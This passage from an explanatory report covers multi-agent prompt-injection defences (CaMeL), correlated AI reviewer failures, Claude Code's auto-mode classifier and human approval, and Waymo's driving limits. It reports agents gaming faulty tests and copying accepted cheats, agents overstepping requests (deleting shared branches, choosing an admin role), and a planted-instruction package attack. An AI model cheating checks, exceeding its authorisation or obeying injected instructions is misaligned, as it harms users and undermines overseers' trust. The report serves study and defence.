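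They also prove that the problem is general. Their theorem covers systems in which the agents form a tree, where the user talks only to the top agent and every other agent takes instructions from exactly one parent. If such a system has at least two agents and any of its tools returns untrusted data, the system lacks control-flow integrity even if every agent has that property.

The proof assumes that agents are flexible in two ways. For any tool an agent has, some instruction will make the agent use it and report the result. For any two tools, some instruction will make the agent use the first and then send the second something based on the result. Other agents count as tools. If an agent with a tool that returns untrusted data has another agent below it, some request will make it pass the data down inside an instruction. If it has only a parent, the parent can ask for the data and then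 send the data back in a second instruction. In either case, a planning model reads untrusted text.

These assumptions are mild, because agents that could not pass results to one another would hardly be worth combining. But the theorem shows only that at least one request opens the gap, and most requests may not. Protecting each agent separately still blocks attacks that depend on taking over the agent that reads the planted text. Peters-Gill and colleagues tried one such attack five times, and it failed each time.

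*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) uses a much more general model and similarly concludes that agents that are provably safe alone can be unsafe as a group. The paper also proves that no algorithm can decide, for every possible agent, whether that agent will ever run a dangerous program. Engineers can still prove properties of a particular design, as they do for ordinary software.

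The repaired version, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two channels. One carries a written instruction, which the receiving agent's planning model reads. The other carries data from tools, which the planning model can refer to by name but cannot see. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and it preserves the record of where data came from as the data moves between agents. The Chiller 6 run used this version. The second agent's planning model could refer to a list of available sensors, and it wrote a program to fetch the list without seeing its contents.

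The user's request and other trusted information then determine every plan in the tree. This guarantee depends on the interpreter, and Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that their interpreter can miss some indirect influences, such as when untrusted data controls whether a program changes a value. They have not extended the proof to agents that share a memory or message one another freely.

### What the division costs

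Peters-Gill and colleagues measured the protection on a standard set of tasks, such as managing email and making payments, dividing the tools among two to four specialist agents under an orchestrator. They ran 949 attacks on each of five models in each arrangement. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with the repair.

The 12.9% comes mostly from two older models, GPT-4.1 at 36.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 24.6%. The 0.2% is about nine successes in 4,745 attempts, all through the gap between agents. The repair therefore closed a gap that rarely mattered in this test, although an attacker who knew about it could target it.

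They measured the cost on AssetOpsBench, using 112 tasks in managing industrial equipment. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | With the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4 | 67.0 | 67.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5 | 82.1 | 79.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2 | 64.3 | 48.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9 | 55.4 | 50.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 64.3 | 20.5 | 26.8 |

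Applying CaMeL to each agent lowered performance by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The repair lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average and 0.85 points for those two.

Most of the failures happened because the planning model had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. An ordinary agent can take an extra step when it finds something unexpected, but a CaMeL agent can take only the steps in its program. In some cases, one agent could not find data for the right machine or dates and returned similar data instead, and the higher-level program continued anyway.

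A stronger model probably loses less because it can foresee more of these problems and plan for them. If that continues, CaMeL will reduce performance less as AI improves, whereas in the earlier worked example, restricting a more capable AI meant giving up more. The evidence is mixed, though. Using CaMeL on each agent lowered Fable 5's score by 21.4 points, more than the 16.9 points lost by the weaker GPT-4.1, and each score has a margin of error of roughly six to nine points. On the harmless tasks in the other benchmark, the repaired design lowered GPT-5.5's score by about 21 points and GPT-4.1's by about 54.

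The drawback is also unlikely to disappear entirely. When someone tells an agent to do whatever their manager requests in the latest email, they want the plan to come from outside text, and better foresight does not help with that.

A company might abandon CaMeL even if it reduced the number of finished tasks only slightly, because customers notice unfinished tasks every day but may never notice an attack that CaMeL prevented. No attack in the test succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so a company using that model would see fewer finished tasks and no benefit. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this result doesn't mean the model is immune, because attackers who could adapt their methods succeeded against every leading model tested in a large public competition.

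### Permissions that are harmless until combined

Agents can also gain too much authority through one another without any outsider's help. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) argues that reviewers applying least privilege miss this because they check permissions one at a time. The paper proposes a principle of least autonomy, under which reviewers count both what an agent can do itself and what it could bring about by influencing other agents.

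The method starts with a tree of the company's resources, sorted into divisions, departments and teams. The distance between two resources is

distance = *F* / 2^(2*D* + 1)

where *D* is the depth in the tree of the smallest unit that contains both, counting the whole company as 0, and *F* runs from 1 to 2 according to how sensitive they are. In Parisel's example, *F* is 1.75 for highly sensitive resources. Two of them in the same team are about 0.014 apart. If one belongs to finance and the other to engineering, within the same division, they are about 0.22 apart, and in different divisions 0.875.

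The reviewer then draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write something the second reads, or if the two can exchange messages, provided that their permissions also span some minimum distance. An agent's effective autonomy consists of its own permissions and those of every agent it can reach by following the arrows. The company caps the distance that effective autonomy may span, approves each arrow, and looks for forbidden patterns, such as an agent that can influence whoever approves its requests.

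In one of Parisel's examples, an agent submits evidence to support a release and gets access to the material once a second agent approves. Neither agent's effective autonomy spans more than 0.22, against a cap of 0.5, so reviewing each agent separately would find nothing wrong. The method flags the pair because the first agent supplies the evidence that the second reads. Separation of duties among people has the same weakness. For example, Leeson's manager let him draft the reply to the exchange's complaint.

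But most approvals rely on evidence from the applicant, so the method would flag many ordinary arrangements. Parisel offers it as a way to find cases that deserve closer review. The method counts any message channel as influence in both directions, so it may treat a team whose members can all message one another as though each member held everyone's permissions, even if something like multi-CaMeL filters the messages. It also puts reading a file and deleting it at a distance of zero, because both involve the same resource. Parisel applies the method only to an invented company, so nobody yet knows how well its warnings match real problems.

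Any such review needs to establish which agent did what. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2026) reports that most companies let agents reuse the credentials of a person or a service. When agents pass work along a chain, the records may not show which one acted.

Dividing a task can also hide its purpose from the agents doing it. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) gave harmful web-browsing tasks to GPT-4o. A single agent completed 10% of them, but a coordinator with several specialists completed 27% to 38%, apparently because no specialist saw enough of the task to recognise the harm. Agents that dealt with one another directly and could each see the whole aim completed 7%, though they also finished fewer harmless tasks. The newer GPT-5.4 completed no more than 3% in any arrangement.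 Results for writing code differed, and no arrangement was safest in every case.

In Drexler's open agency, designers tell each system only what its task requires so that the systems cannot easily collude. But this restriction may also keep an honest system from noticing that something is wrong.

### Agents that fail together

CaMeL's reader has no tools, so it does not matter whether the reader and the planner share flaws. It matters a great deal when one agent has to catch another's mistakes. Suppose two reviewers each miss a share *m* of faults, and their misses have a correlation of ρ (rho). The share that both miss is

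*m*² + ρ*m*(1 − *m*)

If two AI reviewers each miss 10% of faults and their misses are independent, only 1% of faults get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, that share rises to 5.5%, so the second reviewer catches less than half of what the first one missed.

Using models from different companies may not do much to prevent shared errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because two sensible forecasters who both give an event a 70% chance will be wrong by the same amount if it doesn't happen, even if they share no flaw. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes the related point that models can agree more than chance would predict simply because some questions are harder than others. However,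 *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) adjusted for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce and still found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend.

Agents that would fail separately can also start to fail together by copying one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most of them using OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test and told agents to report a task they could not complete.

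In Vaid's experiments, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. If two agents each have a 7% chance of cheating and act independently, both will cheat about 0.5% of the time. If the second sees the first one's cheat accepted, that rises to about 6.6%.

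The 94% figure is for gpt-5.6-luna. GPT-4.1 cheated 86% of the time when it could see a single accepted cheat, compared with 9% otherwise, and gpt-5.6-terra cheated 58% of the time, compared with 17%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

Agents may copy because acceptance looks like permission, or because the record shows them code that works. Vaid found signs of both. When Vaid added a line about an audit that had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat, copying fell from 96% to 68%. This suggests that permission matters, but most agents still copied. A warning from an honest agent helped much more if it came before the cheat was accepted. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat and 82% copied an accepted one.

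Vaid also tried a separate AI reviewer, which rejected 171 of 172 cheats. The reviewer was another copy of gpt-5.6-luna, so a model can be a good check on the work of its own copies. But the rejected cheats stayed in the record, and 34% of the agents that saw them went on to cheat. Removing them might prevent this, though Vaid did not test it.

Cheating also spread without labels. In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts.

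In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found that cheating can pass between different models. They trained a small open model that learned to cheat, then showed its code to other models as examples. Claude Opus 4.7 copied the cheat in 52% to 85% of its submissions, depending on how many examples it saw, while GPT-5.5 did so in fewer than 1%. Vaid's experiments had the opposite result, with the OpenAI models copying and the Claude model resisting. A company therefore cannot safely choose a checker by its maker's reputation, or by how well it resisted a different kind of cheat. Hu and colleagues found that a separate AI verifier reduced the number of cheats that got through but also rejected some honest work.

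Vaid recommends that a system mark work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. A company could also stop its agents from seeing one another's work, but then they could not build on it, which is much of the reason for using a team.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends testing the complete system of agents before deployment, over many rounds of interaction, because some failures take time to develop. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives similar advice and adds that separate deployments may fail together if they share models or tools. Such tests take more work than checking each agent once, and a company would have to repeat them whenever it replaced a model or added an agent.

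## Human approval of agents' actions in Claude Code and in companies

The security designs in the last two sections mostly use software to check what an agent does. A simpler check is to make the agent ask a person first. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software, began with this rule. It could read a programmer's files freely but asked for approval before every file change and every command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), an academic catalogue of agents on the market, records the same requirement.

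If a programmer asked Claude Code to fix a failing test, it would look for the fault, show the exact command it proposed to run, and wait. This divides authority, because only the programmer can let the command run. Nobody has to predict what access the job will need, which is the hard part of setting permissions for each task, but the arrangement works only if the programmer reads the commands.

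### How users gave up the prompts

Users approve 97% of the prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because if one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks. Users have more reasons to reject a plan, since plans are partly a matter of taste, but the gap still suggests that they read plans more closely than commands.

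By June 2026, 25% of interactive sessions began in a mode that switches off approval prompts. About half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without asking, and that share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. These rules were often broader than they looked. For example, 43% of users had approved everything run through a general programming tool such as Python, which can do nearly anything a direct command can.

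Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers late 2025 and early 2026, reports that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. That is a sensible way to supervise work that can be undone, but interrupting an agent after it has deleted a database doesn't restore the data.

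So human approval had largely stopped limiting agents before Anthropic changed the default. Users gave agents more authority by clicking "don't ask again", without having to decide that agents deserved it. Each click saved a few seconds, and usually nothing bad happened afterwards.

### A second model takes over the reviewing

In March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a second model, called the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. It began as a trial feature on one business plan and became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans on 14 August. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that it would become the default in most Claude apps the following week. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) records that recent versions of Claude Code start in auto mode on every plan. Some sessions still start with approval prompts, such as those of organisations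 whose accounts use the settings for American health-privacy law.

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, actions that only read information go ahead without review. So do changes to files inside the project, because programmers can inspect and reverse them later. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including commands and requests to websites. The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, leaning towards blocking. If it would block the action, it checks again with step-by-step reasoning, which clears most false alarms.

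The classifier has to determine whether the user authorised the action. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and tried to delete those that matched a pattern. Auto mode should block this, because the deletion is irreversible and the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

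When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer alternative. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the approval prompts resume.

Two models from one company may share flaws, so Anthropic restricts what the classifier reviewing the agent's actions can see. It gets the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the text that its tools return. The agent therefore can't argue the classifier into approving an action, and an instruction planted in a web page can't reach the classifier directly. However, the classifier also loses some context. If the agent proposes to cancel job abc123, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up that ID or invented it.

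In March, Anthropic tested the system on 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in real sessions, and it missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. The system also blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions in a sample of 10,000. Anthropic wrote that for someone who carefully approved every action by hand, auto mode was "arguably a regression".

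### People and the model compared

By August, Anthropic had evidence that few people review so carefully. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, and the testers knew they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it had no effect, but the vendor recorded the answer.

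Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often each caught a command the other missed, which is enough to work out how often both caught it and how often neither did.

| | Model blocked | Model allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Person refused** | 137 | 6 |
| **Person approved** | 800 | 110 |

In this study, requiring both a tester and the model to approve every command would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the model stopped alone. If the testers' chance of catching a command had not depended on whether the model caught it, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the model missed, rather than six.

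The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the model's rate stayed level. This decline is approval fatigue, but fatigue explains only part of the problem, because even fresh testers approved about five in six dangerous commands. Many people probably find computer commands hard to judge even when they aren't tired, whereas a plan in ordinary English is easier to challenge.

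The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a bad command could not damage anything of theirs. A programmer guarding an employer's database might check more carefully. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which may have made them more careful than usual. The study counted only failures to block bad commands, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The result therefore has to be read alongside the rate of false alarms, and the published rate of 0.4% comes from an earlier version of auto mode used by Anthropic's own staff.

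Anthropic's comparison of real sessions avoids the artificial setting but has other problems. Anthropic used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged for review, and only from accounts whose owners had agreed to let it use their data. A model then graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Deleting rows from a live database, for example, counted as serious harm. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

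These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show how often harm occurs in ordinary use. The comparison could also mislead if the safety systems flagged the two kinds of session differently. For example, if they flagged many auto mode sessions only because the classifier had blocked something, those harmless sessions would lower auto mode's percentage without making anyone safer. Users also chose for themselves whether to use auto mode at the time, and those who chose it may have differed in skill or in the work they did. The difference is in the same direction as in the tester study, but this comparison is weaker evidence of its size.

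A safer check can still lead to more harm if agents do much more work under it. In the tester study, people let through 86% of dangerous commands and the model let through 11%, so agents would have to propose nearly eight times as many dangerous commands before more got through than under manual approval. Based on the flagged sessions, the figure is about 2.6 times. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about customers, reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions. The amount of work is evidently growing too, though not necessarily ninefold.

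### What outsiders found

Tests by outside researchers have had mixed results. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) used deliberately ambiguous requests and found that auto mode let through most of the unauthorised actions, though it warns against comparing this result with Anthropic's. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used other companies' models as both agent and reviewer, and found that auto mode reduced harm only modestly compared with no approval at all.

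The results on deliberate attacks look better. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, spent two weeks attacking the classifier with synthetic misconduct, and the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Another company, Trajectory Labs, ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each against three recent Claude models in auto mode, and none of the attempts succeeded. But attacks succeeded only about 0.09% of the time against Anthropic's latest models even with the permission checks switched off, so this test mostly shows that the models themselves resist such attacks and could show little about what the classifier adds.

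In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) agrees that auto mode is better than asking people to approve a stream of commands. He also points to the 11% it missed and wants more independent confirmation. As an example of an attack that might get through, he describes project instructions that tell the agent to fetch some files with a particular package before running the tests. The command looks routine, but the package steals data. Willison's answer is to look for ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

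### Which limits are still hard

Under the old default, a person had to approve a command before an agent could run it. Under auto mode, another AI must approve it instead, and the user relies on that AI's judgement for thousands of decisions. A user can still watch the session, but somebody who leaves an agent working overnight cannot check an action before it happens. A better reviewer makes misuse less likely to succeed, but the agent's account has the same access as before, so the loss the role permits (*L* in the earlier worked example) is unchanged.

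Anthropic has kept some limits that don't depend on a model. A user or company can write a deny rule, which blocks a named command or tool in every mode. According to Anthropic's documentation, these rules are enforced by Claude Code's ordinary software, "not by the model". Anthropic says a rule that a company sets centrally takes effect before the classifier checks the action, and that an employee can't override it.

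Other limits are less firm than they sound. The classifier should never approve the actions that Anthropic calls "hard denies", such as sending a company's secrets to an outside address. The user can't persuade it to make an exception, but it still has to recognise that an action belongs in this category. Users can also set limits in conversation, for example by writing "don't push" to tell the agent not to send its changes to the shared copy of the program. The classifier will enforce such a limit, but Anthropic warns that the limit can be lost if the software shortens a long conversation and drops the message that set it. For anyone who needs a guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule.

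For some users, auto mode is stricter than their previous settings. It suspends broad rules that let an agent run anything through Python, and it restores a check for people who had switched off all the prompts. In one case inside Anthropic, a user asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the account. The classifier blocked the action because the role didn't match the request. A user who had bypassed the prompts would not have had this check.

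Clarifying questions from the agent are another safeguard, and this one may be weakening. In February, Anthropic reported that on complex tasks Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and called these stops an important kind of oversight. But auto mode now encourages Claude to keep working without asking clarifying questions, unless the user's instructions call for them. This probably suits people who want to leave an agent alone for hours, though it also gives them fewer chances to notice a misunderstanding.

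Several of the customers in Vorwerck's article keep human approval for particular jobs. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto checks each action by hand when an agent works on live infrastructure. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, uses auto mode for all his coding but reviews the comments Claude writes on colleagues' work before they go out. A manager at Garner Health has configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic chose these customers to promote the product, so they are weak evidence of typical practice, but their approach fits the evidence. Someone who approves a few consequential actions a day knows why each one matters and has more time for it than someone who approves a hundred routine ones.

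### More code and not much more software

Anthropic also reports that auto mode users on its business plans submit about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared program. It doesn't say how much of the difference auto mode caused, and the most active programmers may have adopted it first. Even if auto mode caused all of it, a pull request is only a step towards software that people use.

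*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured how much of the extra coding activity from AI tools leads to released software. The study combined data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers with records of their AI use, and compared those who took up AI tools with similar developers. Tools that complete a line of code raised coding activity by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the total increase to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%. But according to MIT Sloan's September summary of the research, projects rose by 50% and releases by 30%. A check of four app marketplaces found moderately more new apps and no increase in total use.

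The researchers attribute the gap to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose output depends equally on AI work *A* and human work *H*, both starting at 1. With an elasticity of 0.25, the standard formula is

output = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

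If AI work rises by 180% and human work stays the same, output rises by about 24%. Even unlimited AI work could raise output by only 26%. The equal weights are an illustrative assumption, but the result is close to the 30% the researchers observed.

IT Brew reports that the same study found 65% more pull requests and 20% more releases with agents that work alongside a programmer. If the gain from auto mode shrank in the same proportion, 25% more pull requests would become about 8% more releases. Removing the prompts may therefore help much less than a manager who counts pull requests would think. But it also saves programmers time and annoyance immediately.

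Human review of finished code is presumably one of the remaining bottlenecks, and it is also a safety check. By default, the classifier blocks an agent from merging a pull request that no person has approved. A company that wants its number of releases to grow as fast as its amount of code has a reason to relax that rule next.

### Do other organisations still require approval?

Surveys from October 2026 suggest that the change goes well beyond programmers. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. 70% said their organisations now let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier, and 62% agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. Only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent took. Most agreed that limiting an AI's access matters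 more than predicting every threat, but the fewest named defining what an agent may do as one of their two main controls.

JumpCloud, which sells software for managing access to company systems, surveyed 800 IT leaders in Britain and the United States. Its co-founder writes in ITPro's *AI agents are gaining employee-level access* that a quarter of organisations require human review before high-risk AI actions, down from 40% six months earlier. Some of that fall could reflect a different mix of companies in the two surveys.

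Both sets of figures come through security vendors, which gain customers when companies worry about their agents. JumpCloud's co-founder was presenting his own company's research, and an Illumio executive explains the other survey's results. The Illumio executive says that companies put off restricting an agent until they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". This fits what happened in Claude Code, but it could also help Illumio win customers.

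Usage records provide evidence that doesn't depend on what managers tell a vendor. For its February study, Anthropic examined nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on its models. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. About 8,000 actions (0.8%) appeared irreversible. Human involvement was lower for complex tasks (67%) than for the simplest ones (87%), perhaps because people don't want to approve hundreds of steps.

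Unlike a security vendor, Anthropic benefits if agents appear to be under control. Its figures rely on Claude's own classifications and cover only one developer's customers. They predate the October surveys, so they can't be used to check the reported fall in human review. They do suggest that most actions by agents still had some human involvement in early 2026. If the later fall is real, it is evidence against the prediction that businesses will keep AI under control out of self-interest, which a later section discusses.

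Government officials disagree about how much human involvement to require, as MeriTalk (2026) reports from a discussion in Washington on 21 October. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, said that a human always has to be in the loop. Rudolf Rojas, who leads security work at the Department of Agriculture, doubted that agencies with limited contract support could keep a person involved at every step, especially after cutbacks. He would let agents do the work and report back, while the department restricted their privileges and monitored its networks continuously.

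Under Phogat's rule, a person who approves an action can be held accountable for it, an advantage that the tester study could not measure. That matters at an agency whose decisions can stop someone at a border. But if officials approve commands as readily as the testers did, the rule will more often identify who is responsible for a mistake than prevent one. Rojas said he would not want to give an agent his own privileges. His approach doesn't require anyone to stay alert through hundreds of prompts, but his department would need enough staff to keep the agents' permissions narrow as their work changed.

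## Driverless cars and the conditions they may drive in

A driverless taxi steers and brakes continuously, so nobody can approve its decisions one at a time. Regulators and companies instead limit the conditions it may drive in. Engineers call the approved conditions its operational design domain, which can cover areas, types of road, speeds and weather. The domain is a bounded mandate that a company can widen as evidence about its cars accumulates. Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has been widening its domain since 2018, but had to narrow it in November 2026.

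### Who sets the limits, and what happens at the edge

In California, a company proposes a domain and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approves or rejects it. The California Public Utilities Commission then reviews the company's plan for keeping passengers safe. According to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004*, the DMV approved a large expansion of Waymo's domain on 21 November 2025. Review of the safety plan lasted until 14 August 2026, when the commission issued its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026).

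The DMV also enforces the limits. Rules it adopted in April 2026 let it place targeted restrictions on a fleet, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). Emergency officials can now send a company an electronic request to clear its cars from an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Texas requires less of companies. It has allowed driverless cars since 2017, but lawmakers did not require companies to register or to make emergency plans with local police until this year.

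Some limits on where and when a driverless car may drive are easier to enforce than others. City limits and freeway ramps appear on a map, so a company can leave the roads beyond them out of its cars' routes. Floods and roadworks are temporary, so a car may have to recognise them itself. It has no driver to take over, so it must then stop, find another way or contact a remote worker for advice. Stopping can cause problems too, as it did when Waymo's cars shut down during a power cut in San Francisco.

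A car can also fail to recognize conditions it shouldn't drive in. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, describes cars that might slow for a flooded lane on faster roads but not stop. A flood in San Antonio swept away one empty Waymo. While it worked on a repair, Waymo changed where and when its cars could operate, and in May it suspended all service in four southern cities because of extreme weather, SFist (2026) reported. Suspending service during a storm means the cars don't have to judge how deep the water is.

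### How Waymo's role grew

In October 2018, Waymo received California's first permit to test cars with nobody at the wheel. It limited the tests to five towns around its headquarters, explaining, "We know this area well" (Hawkins, 2018). To test elsewhere, it would need the DMV's permission.

By December 2023, Waymo had a crash record covering 7.1 million driverless miles in Phoenix, Los Angeles and San Francisco. Its cars had 85% fewer injury crashes than it estimated human drivers would have over the same distance, according to TechYes (2023). In 2024, it began driverless freeway trips in Phoenix, with employees as the first passengers. By June 2025, the record covered 96 million miles, and the newsletter Understanding AI put the reduction in injury crashes at about 80%.

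Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public on 12 November 2025, starting with selected riders in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. One rider said in FOX 11's *Driverless Waymo taxis begin operating on Los Angeles freeways* that the car stayed mostly in the right-hand lanes and never went above the 65 mph limit. Nine days after the launch, the DMV approved the expansion mentioned above, which added San Diego, Sacramento and other parts of the state to Waymo's California domain. Until then, the domain had mainly covered the San Francisco Peninsula, San Jose and the city of Los Angeles, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*.

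Much of the public evidence for each step came from the narrower role that Waymo was leaving. Waymo presented its freeway service as building on millions of miles on city streets, but its own managers knew that freeways were different. *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* (Baron) quotes co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov, who calls freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master". Pierre Kreitmann, an engineering director, adds that collisions are more severe on freeways, and that construction and police activity can be different there. In the earlier worked example's terms, freeways raised *L*, the possible loss, and might raise *p* too.

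Waymo could hardly have collected evidence about freeway driving without driving on freeways, and starting with employees was sensible. But the cars in a small trial will rarely encounter an unusual situation often enough to show how they handle it.

### The closed lanes

On two days in April 2026, Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into roadworks in Phoenix six times. On 18 May, seven cars drove between cones into closed freeway lanes in the Bay Area. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributes the May incidents to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Waymo took its cars off freeways, recalled 3,871 of them and updated the software. According to the filing, the cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, though Holt (2026) was still reporting the restart on 29 July in *Waymos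 are starting to run on freeways again*.

The repair did not stop the cars from entering closed lanes. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight more incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, describes video of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

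Waymo first tried a partial limit. On 6 November it adjusted its cars' operating range so they would be less likely to enter closed lanes, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese report on the recall filing. Three more cars entered a coned-off construction area on 9 November, and Waymo added further restrictions over the next two days.

On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any California freeway, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the DMV said the latest incidents had happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo's corrective measures. To return to the freeways, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

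Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California has no authority. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the company kept testing on freeways with trained staff at the wheel, which lets it gather evidence without giving the software sole control. Service on city streets continued, at more than half a million rides a week.

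Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, each covering 4,488 cars. One concerned the closed lanes, and the other followed a collision in which a car had stopped for a police officer's signal, lost sight of the officer behind passing traffic and then moved off. Waymo had already corrected the fault involving the officer's signal, but on 30 November it still had no permanent remedy for the one involving closed lanes. It has continued to widen its role in other ways. In early December it opened its service to teenagers in six more cities, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*.

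### What 271 million miles can and cannot show

Waymo publishes a comparison of its cars' crash rates with those of human drivers. By June 2026, it covered 271.3 million miles driven with nobody at the wheel. The rates below are crashes per million miles, regardless of who was at fault.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
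| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

Waymo counts its own crashes from reports that federal rules require. It calculates the human rates from police records and traffic volumes in the same areas, giving more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. About 32% of human injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, and the airbag figures, which are not corrected this way, also show a reduction. Waymo has published the basic method in a peer-reviewed journal article, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025).

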